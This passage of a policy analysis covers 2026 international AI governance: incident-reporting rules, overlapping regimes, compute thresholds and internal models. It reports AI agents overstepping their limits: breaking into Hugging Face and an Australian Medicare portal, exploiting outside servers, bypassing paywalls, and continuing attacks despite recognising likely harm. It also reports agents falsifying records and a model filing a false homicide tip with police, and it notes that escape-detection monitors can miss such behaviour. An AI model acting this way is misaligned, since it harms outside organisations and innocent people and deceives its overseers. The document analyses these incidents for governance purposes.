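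Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee went further in its early advice to Albanese on 12 October, which called for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in the country.

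That condition would give Australia little power over a developer that trains its models elsewhere. Placing experts inside the companies could address the problem more directly, because they might have heard about the breach in August, but Australia would need the companies' consent or the American government's help.

The government's own review produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. That article's title overstates the result because, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, the recommendations create no duty to report and set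 no start date. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see how it judged its own agencies.

The review also raised the possibility of a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking laws usually punish a person who intends to get into a system without permission, and OpenAI says that nobody there intended this. A "failure to prevent" offence would make the company liable unless it had taken adequate precautions. Since 2024, Australia has applied the same idea to companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. The offence would give AI developers a reason to supervise their agents, because liability would not depend on proving what any person or AI intended.

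### October: Anthropic's report and the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its Claude models took during evaluations and internal use, some of them on US government websites. The models had exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

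The false tip is the best documented case:

- 18 July: Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, is inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reaches a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and fills in the form for tips. It claims to remember seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a culprit.
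- 9 October: Anthropic describes the incident publicly, 83 days after the tip. The Philadelphia police confirm it and call the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. They put that delay at two months, so Anthropic may have told them before it told the public.

The police site's spam filter caught the false tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The mistake is understandable, but a more convincing tip on a site with a weaker filter could have sent investigators after an innocent person.

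Anthropic had already tightened its controls after other incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor might well have missed the false tip, because Claude was meant to have internet access in that test and used an ordinary web form. In October Anthropic therefore switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

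Anthropic judged the earlier break-ins to be misaligned but narrow. In its September assessment, it stressed that each had involved a single copy of Claude, which kept trying to solve the exercise it had been given, did not hide evidence and sometimes tried to stop. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, hundreds of agents cooperated and some falsified records. A less reassuring result in the same assessment was that Mythos 5 still attacked after Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, even though the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

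No authority is known to have ordered these changes. The Commission sent its November questions to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and the Philadelphia police could do little except complain publicly.

### Which channels worked

Ordinary cybersecurity work and the companies' own searches uncovered all three incidents. Publicity also helped, since OpenAI found the Australian breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review its records. As far as is publicly known, no government first learned of any of the three through a statutory incident report.

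The definitions are part of the reason. The Hugging Face attack is the strongest candidate for a report under the EU code, which lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during testing, which the AI Act partly exempts, but one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already reaching customers. In California the attack could count only under the fourth category, deception of the developer, because nobody died or was injured. The falsified transcripts bring it close to that category. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether they also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, as the category requires.

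The Medicare breach fits the reporting rules even less well. It was probably not a critical safety incident in California because it injured nobody, and it fits the European rules poorly because it involved an internal model and a victim outside Europe. The false tip would not qualify as a reportable incident anywhere. A developer could have complied with every American and European incident rule in force that summer without telling Australia anything.

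OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August and could have telephoned the Australian government that week without a law requiring it, which would have helped Australia somewhat. A law with the EU's five-day deadline would have required notice by 17 August, more than three weeks before the actual email. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required it two days earlier. Under either rule, about two months would already have passed since the break-in, because OpenAI had not noticed it.

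That exposes a weakness in deadlines that start at discovery. A company that never checks what its agents did has nothing to report, while one that reviews billions of runs finds incidents and gets blamed for them. OpenAI deserves some credit for checking. A better rule would keep the deadline but also require developers to monitor agents that can reach the internet, including those in training and internal tests, and to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission.

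The main objection to faster reporting, raised in the Frontier Model Forum's advice to the May workshop, is that short deadlines leave no time for thorough analysis. A hasty first report may well be wrong, as early accounts of the agents' motives at Hugging Face were. The EU code's short first report, followed by regular updates, is already a reasonable answer. OpenAI could have sent Australia the same five paragraphs in August and the details later. A broader definition would also bring in many trivial cases, such as a tip that ends up in a spam folder. Regulators could receive those in a periodic summary, provided the people affected hear about them at once.

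The same advice included a warning to governments not to treat a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond, and the Australian case supports this. Albanese's announcement came 14 days after OpenAI's email. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email, and no one at Services Australia asked OpenAI a question until day twelve. A single, staffed contact point for AI incidents would have removed much of that delay without changing the law on developers.

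## How the arrangements connect with one another

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR studied how the agents had behaved, the European Commission sent OpenAI questions, and California took the company to court. Each acted under a different authority, and no known rule required any of them to share what it learned with the others. Political scientists disagree about whether a patchwork like this is a weakness or the best governments can realistically get.

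### The case for overlap and the case against

Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose collection of overlapping institutions can do better than any single climate treaty that governments would actually accept. Governments had tried for years to build one comprehensive system for cutting emissions, while a UN convention, an ozone treaty that also reduced greenhouse gases, development banks and clubs of large emitters each dealt with part of the problem. With separate institutions, countries willing to act on one part need not wait for agreement on the rest, and each institution can revise its rules as knowledge improves.

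Keohane and Victor attached conditions, including that the parts should reinforce one another, the rules should be clear, and the institutions should answer to the people they affect. Even so, they saw little reason to think the climate institutions would cut emissions fast enough.

States can connect public and private arrangements by steering private schemes, which Abbott and Snidal call orchestration. A state can do this gently, by bringing companies together and lending them expertise and prestige. It can also attach legal consequences to what the companies have agreed.

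In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a central body with fragmented governance. When several institutions cover one subject, governments and companies can choose whichever suits them best, a practice known as forum shopping. Fragmentation also burdens small countries, which cannot afford to send specialists to every meeting. A well-designed central body could ease both problems. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp also found that central organisations tend to be slow and hard to reform, and that strict rules deter countries from joining. They concluded that getting stuck with a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation, and that someone should monitor whether the separate institutions coordinate on their own.

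### Which arrangements companies join

Companies have ample opportunity for forum shopping among voluntary arrangements because they can decline any of them. The table shows which of six arrangements each of eight developers has publicly joined.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | CAISI agreement | Safety chapter of EU code | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
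| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not by June 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | None announced | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | None announced | No | No | No |

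Meta's choices look most like forum shopping. It joined the Seoul commitments and the Forum, where nobody checks its conduct. It also joined the Accord, under which it hires its own auditor. It stayed out of the EU code, which would have required it to send officials its unredacted safety framework, and in June it had still not agreed to let CAISI test its models. Meta gave legal reasons for rejecting the code, so the pattern does not prove a motive.

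Anthropic and OpenAI joined every arrangement, which is hard to explain if companies always look for the weakest forum. They may gain more from government trust than a company with other large businesses does, or they may want rules that also bind their competitors. Forum shopping also has limits. Meta, for example, cannot opt out of California's law, or of the AI Act for a model it offers in Europe.

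Overlap also makes it harder to say who should act. Britain's access agreements were with American developers. When the White House asked those developers to keep new models from UK AISI, neither Britain nor the companies had a body to appeal to. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, several institutions had some interest in the company's conduct, but none was responsible for telling Australia.

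Keohane and Victor's optimism fits technical repairs much better than warnings or penalties. In 2025, UK AISI found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI fixed them in products that people use worldwide. A hospital in Kenya benefited even though Kenya's government had no agreement with UK AISI or OpenAI. Repairs spread this way because one company runs the same model for everyone, whereas somebody has to deliver a warning or penalty in each country.

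### How a company policy became law

The published safety framework is the best example of these arrangements building on one another. It began as METR's suggestion and Anthropic's policy in September 2023, and by January 2026 California law required developers to publish one.

| Step | Who needs a framework | Who can read it | What can happen if the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, from September 2023 | Nobody | The public | Criticism |
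| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed | The public, with omissions | Criticism |
| EU code, July 2025 | Signatories that have a model with systemic risk | The AI Office, in full | An investigation under the AI Act and, since August 2026, a fine |
| SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Large frontier developers | The public, with omissions | A lawsuit by California's attorney general |

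This sequence involved both forms of orchestration. Britain and South Korea persuaded companies in several countries to adopt a practice that a few had already started. The EU and California then gave it legal force. Legislators could draw on the companies' documents, so they almost certainly moved faster than negotiators of a single treaty would have.

The rule hardened unevenly across the three components of legal character that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues proposed: obligation, delegation and precision. Companies initially had no obligation, but now have a legal duty. Delegation also increased, since the AI Office can question a company about its framework and California can sue over one. Precision barely changed, because companies still define their own levels of risk.

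So far, the duty to publish a plan has passed from one regime to the next more easily than the duty to stop. The EU code keeps a version of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot control, but California's SB 53 does not require a framework to include any condition for stopping, and New York dropped its proposed ban on unreasonably risky releases.

### When one regime accepts compliance with another

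A company that operates under several regimes would like one set of documents to satisfy all of them. The laws on frontier AI contain few provisions for this.

The EU's voluntary code of practice is linked to the AI Act, but both are European. Article 39 of the Act allows inspection bodies from non-EU countries that have an agreement with the EU to be authorised to assess high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It does not cover the supervision of general-purpose models.

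SB 53 has a clearer rule, but it covers only incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, California treats it as compliant for as long as it meets that standard. If it falls short, it has broken California's law as well. The federal standard does not have to require developers to send their reports to California.

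California guards against the main danger of recognizing another standard, which is that companies will choose the easiest regulator. It decides beforehand whether the other standard is strict enough, and it can still act if a company ignores that standard. But only US federal documents qualify, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not fulfill a company's duties in California, and the company's lawyers have to examine each event twice.

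A looser link in SB 53 could matter more. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If an international body or the Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publishes a good testing standard, every large developer covered by the law will have to explain publicly how it uses such standards. A developer could still give a thin explanation, but the standard would gain some legal weight without a new statute.

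For now, companies make most of the connections between these arrangements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers the company's Californian and European duties in one document. This saves work and makes comparison easier for outsiders, but neither regulator has agreed to rely on the other's judgement of the framework.

### Joint tests by the institutes' network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which connects government testers, was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the American institute had already dropped from its own name.

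The network's first three joint exercises concentrated on how to test models.

1. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts when answering from a document.
2. In early 2025, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and looked at whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or give way to jailbreaks. Safeguards varied in strength between languages. The participants also compared human reviewers with an AI that graded the answers, and found that the AI grader's reliability varied too.
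3. In mid-2025, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants were mainly interested in what makes such a test reliable and paid less attention to how the models scored.

A developer that tests its safeguards only in English may miss a weakness that affects Kenyans who use Kiswahili. Kenya's participation in this work makes it more likely that someone will look for it. Common methods would also help address OpenAI and Anthropic's complaint that CAISI and UK AISI test differently.

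But the exercises did not check unreleased models. The joint British and American tests of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer to doing so, and they depended on a bilateral agreement and the developers' consent. Kenya's membership of the network does not entitle its officials to see a model or a confidential test report.

### Who may pass on a confidential finding

If UK AISI discovers before a release that a model can break into a common type of hospital database, whether it can tell a regulator in another country depends largely on its access agreement with the developer. The full terms of those agreements are secret. Testers clearly share some information with each other. When the American institute announced its first agreements in August 2024, it said it would work with its British partner on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. Passing a finding to an authority that can fine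 the company is more sensitive, because the company gave access on the understanding that testers would help it.

The US Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information unless the law authorises the disclosure. CAISI can avoid this problem by getting the developer's permission, but the developer then controls what is disclosed.

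The AI Act is more explicit. Article 78 requires officials to protect confidential information but allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange it with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that adequately protects confidentiality. In principle, the AI Office could therefore share part of a Model Report with a Brazilian regulator, but Brazil would first need such an arrangement with the EU and would have no right to insist on one.

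Testers' findings can also reach the AI Office through the companies it regulates. Companies that sign the EU code include available reports from outside evaluators in their Model Reports, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If UK AISI gives OpenAI a written report and permits its use, OpenAI can attach it to the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, which has the power to act on the findings.

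The EU's position in the network is more awkward than that of other members because its representative, the AI Office, also supervises developers. Testers from other countries could learn a lot from working with the office, but a developer may ask them not to share sensitive results with it because it can order the developer to withdraw a model. The network would be more useful if its members published a common rule on which findings stay among testers and which dangers are serious enough to report to regulators.

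### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted around 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video, to discuss the risks of advanced AI. They produced a declaration that, unusually, both governments and developers signed. The list of signatories changed as more signatures arrived. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies, and no longer included Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

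The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Among the companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are well-known developers of language models, while Domyn, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia build other or more specialised models. The remaining company is Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack.

Several of the promises are new, or firmer than what came before:

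- **Shutdown:** Developers will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Published results:** The signatories will publish the findings of their evaluations, apart from sensitive ones, in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
- **Whistleblowers:** Governments will offer confidential channels to employees and others who have reasonable concerns about systemic risks.
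- **Harm across borders:** Governments recognise that their laws need to make clear who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including in another country.

The shutdown promise goes beyond the Seoul commitments, which specified when companies should stop but did not require a working way to stop a model in training. It is also a direct response to the Hugging Face break-in. A standard format for results would provide a link that is clearly missing.

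The declaration is much more tentative about incidents. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. They agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. If this text had been in force in June, OpenAI could have followed it and still waited a month to email Australia.

Other promises contain broad exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing arrangements, so a company that already chooses its testers can keep doing so. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. Stanciuc also noted that the text sets no shared limits on risk.

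The missing signatories weaken the declaration more than its wording does. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. For Mistral, the French government and, through EU law, the AI Office can fill that role. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most obvious national authority is American, and the US government has not accepted any part of the declaration.

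The priorities differ slightly between versions. Canada's text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. The addition matters if the signatories act on it, because the declaration otherwise relies heavily on developers to disclose what they know. The declaration assigns no institution to check whether anyone keeps these promises.

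### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Seven weeks earlier, another group of leaders had asked for more in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 21 September, it carried signatures from leaders or ministers of 20 countries and from the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. They included Kenya, South Africa, Germany and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

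The Call asks companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for qualified outsiders. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes a capability threshold.

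An institution with the power to convene states would provide a link that no existing arrangement does. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks in September, the company decided what to do next. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels learned about the model at different times and through different channels, and most governments read about it in the news. With an agreed threshold, such an institution could have convened governments before the release to discuss which hospitals, banks and power companies needed to prepare. It would still need someone to tell it that the threshold had been crossed, and developers hold that information.

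The idea has some support from the companies. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman called for common standards on measuring capabilities and a fast system to report and classify incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that states be able to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested a stronger rule, under which companies would have to share the full record of an agent's actions after an incident so that others could learn how to defend themselves.

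Delangue's proposal would have helped most after the July attack, because METR could examine only the transcripts and dates that OpenAI made available. Full records can contain trade secrets and working attack methods, so a shared system would probably need to limit access to defenders at first. The United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

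### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed a smaller and possibly quicker body. The idea came up when leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met AI executives in June 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reported that Altman suggested an organisation where countries could agree on standards, and that Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018.

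The G20, which brings together the largest economies, created the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 financial crisis. The board's members are mainly finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its charter creates no legal obligations, but members agree to adopt common standards and let other members review their progress. The board publishes a yearly list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. Supervisors from the countries where such a bank operates meet in groups led by the supervisor from its home country to share information and plan for a crisis.

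Similar groups for AI would deal directly with the problem of home countries. American officials would meet regularly about OpenAI with their counterparts from Britain, Brazil and elsewhere, under agreed confidentiality rules, so a government affected by an incident would already know whom to call. Not every country would be a member, though. Brazil belongs to the Financial Stability Board, but Kenya takes part only through a regional group.

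Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has described a board that would evaluate models before their release (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, does not inspect banks. A technology board that tested models would need its own specialists and access to the models, or it would have to rely on CAISI, UK AISI and the other institutes. Relying on the institutes is cheaper and would make their existing tests usable by more governments.

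The Financial Stability Board coordinates supervisors who already have legal power over banks in their own countries. The United States has no equivalent supervisor for frontier developers, which weakens the comparison with finance. The group on OpenAI would therefore lack the official who ought to lead it. CAISI could attend, but it could promise only information that OpenAI had agreed to share. Passing one of the bills in Congress that would create a federal AI regulator might therefore help the Canadian plan as much as another round of diplomacy.

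Canada is still looking for partners for a global tech stability board. On 3 December, its AI minister, Solomon, told reporters that the world needed the board very soon (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised in November also asked the EU to back it. But when reporters asked in September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to funding for Yoshua Bengio's safety research (The Canadian Press, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

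### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree on what Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can trust that AI is used for good purposes and kept from bad actors.

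The aims are broad, and much of this already appears in the Paris Declaration, but two offers add something practical. UK AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has made the institute's expertise available to other countries. If Kenya could ask experienced British testers for help, it would not have to build a large institute of its own.

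UK AISI can teach Kenyan officials how to test a model and help them test an openly available one, but it needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model and might need further consent to discuss the results. Britain also has no dedicated AI law to offer as an example, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will prioritise an international agreement.

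The G20's advantage is that the United States and China both belong to it, so the Compact could connect the home countries of nearly all the leading developers, which neither the Paris Declaration nor the Call for Control does. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both countries' support. But American officials have used the G20 to argue for light regulation. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, the White House's technology-policy chief, Michael Kratsios, credited America's lighter rules with helping its economy, The Logic reported.

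After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to work with Congress but expected it to take time. A Compact that needs every G20 member's agreement in 2027 may be limited to narrow commitments, such as a shared definition of a serious incident and a contact point in each country, though even these would have saved Australia several days in September.

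### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and co-authors put forward a more ambitious design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work roughly like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for regulating AI developers.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted those standards and enforces them.
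3. Each national regulator licenses and inspects the developers in its own territory.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified country. They can also refuse to sell it specialised chips and other things that developers need.

Aviation shows how the pressure can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The United States makes its own assessments against the same standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States and gave them a strong reason to want a better regulator at home. The restriction lasted until Mexico had improved its oversight and regained the top rating in September 2023.

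Certification would give AI regulation the mutual recognition that current laws almost entirely lack. Brazil could rely on an American regulator because an international body had checked that regulator's work, so it would not have to inspect OpenAI or read its secrets. China might also find the scheme easier to accept than foreign inspectors in its laboratories, since Chinese officials would still supervise Chinese companies.

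The threat of exclusion is weakest against the main home countries of frontier AI developers. Mexico needed the American market, but few governments could realistically ban every product that uses an American model, and American companies design most of the advanced chips that a boycott would withhold. The United States would also struggle to qualify for certification without a federal AI regulator. Certification could spread good regulation once the main home countries accept it, but it would be hard to force them to do so.

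## Developers and activities beyond any regulator's reach

A national regulator can supervise only the companies and activities that its laws cover. Some frontier models fall outside every law because legislators defined their terms too narrowly, which they can fix with an amendment. In other cases the law plainly applies, but the developer has no staff, offices or money in the country that passed it. This gap is harder to fix because the developer can ignore the authorities there.

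### Who falls under which arrangement

The table covers twelve leading developers. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use in training, so the entries on California's law are partly estimates.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | CAISI agreement | Safety chapter of EU code | SB 53's fullest duties | White House Accord | Chinese registration rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
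| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Not by June 2026 | No | Likely | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | None announced | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
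| Mistral | Yes | No | None announced | Yes | Unlikely | No | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | None announced | No | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | None announced | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None announced | No | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | None announced | No | Unlikely | No | Yes |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take part in every oversight arrangement open to Western companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have joined none outside China, and Zhipu has joined only one, making a promise at Seoul that it has not kept. The gap in oversight between the two groups is much larger than the gap in capability, which is a matter of months.

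Counting entries is a crude measure because it gives China's mandatory registration rules the same weight as the voluntary Seoul commitments. The table also understates the EU's legal reach because the AI Act binds companies that have not signed the code.

### Compute thresholds

The AI Act and SB 53 both use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough indicator of how dangerous a model might be. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

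The European threshold is easier to adjust. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it to the category, based on factors such as the model's capabilities and number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold itself.

California's officials have no such discretion. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents by excluding all models below the computing threshold, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies,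 or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Some frontier models may have fallen below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations sooner than legislators expected. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, and many took considerably fewer. A LessWrong post, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to a clarification by another Anthropic co-founder that these totals include reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts that stage, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving it out.

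Anthropic almost certainly remains under SB 53. The law covers a company that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan said only "most," so a few of Anthropic's models may exceed that threshold. But a Claude model below it is not a "frontier model" under SB 53. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report on that model, cover it in the required safety framework, or report it to California if it escapes. A competitor that trains only models of this size has no obligations under SB 53, even if those models are just as capable.

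The effect on Anthropic is small for now, because it publishes safety documents for its models anyway and also has legal obligations in Europe. The gap matters more for a company that does only what the law requires.

The EU's lower threshold probably still covers these models, but that may not last. Suppose a company needs 9 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain capability and triples its efficiency every year. It will need 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after, which no longer exceeds the EU threshold.

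DeepSeek has already shown that a capable model can fall below the EU's threshold for training compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers estimate training compute by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, a third of the EU's threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding.

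A lower threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many harmless ones from small companies. Legislators could instead use a developer's total spending on computing. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an hour on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second costs $2, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic's quarterly spending would pay for about 70 such runs. Much of that money goes to serving customers, but total spending would still clearly distinguish Anthropic from a small company.

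OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack a computer. A regulator would need to test capabilities as well.

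Anthropic's disclosure also complicates proposed treaties that would rely on monitoring large data centres. The LessWrong post argues that if developers can train a leading model with less computing power, smaller, unmonitored facilities may soon be enough to build a dangerous one. This worry is reasonable, but besides the training run itself, developers run huge numbers of experiments to find efficient methods, and Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

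### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a new model internally for months before selling it, and few duties apply during that time.

| Arrangement | Before release | On release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company tells the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and assesses and secures it during development | Model Report and technical documents |
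| SB 53 | The safety framework covers internal use, and large developers send California summaries of the risks | Public transparency report |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | None | Security assessment and registration before a public launch |
| CAISI agreements | Tests of models that the developer chooses to provide | Further voluntary tests |

The European duties do not cover a model that a company never offers in the EU. The Act's preamble also says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are unaffected.

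Based on that wording, the Commission could argue that an internal model is essential to a service Europeans use if it writes much of the software behind ChatGPT or checks ChatGPT's answers for danger. But a preamble only helps to interpret a law's articles, and no court has ruled on the point.

In California, a developer must provide a transparency report only when it is "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version", according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The state receives summaries of internal risks, but the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts them from the public-records law, so journalists in California and abroad cannot obtain them.

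These exemptions would matter less if companies sold their best models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in its account of the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A developer that produces three new models in about three months may already have replaced a model by the time California's officials read the quarterly summary covering it.

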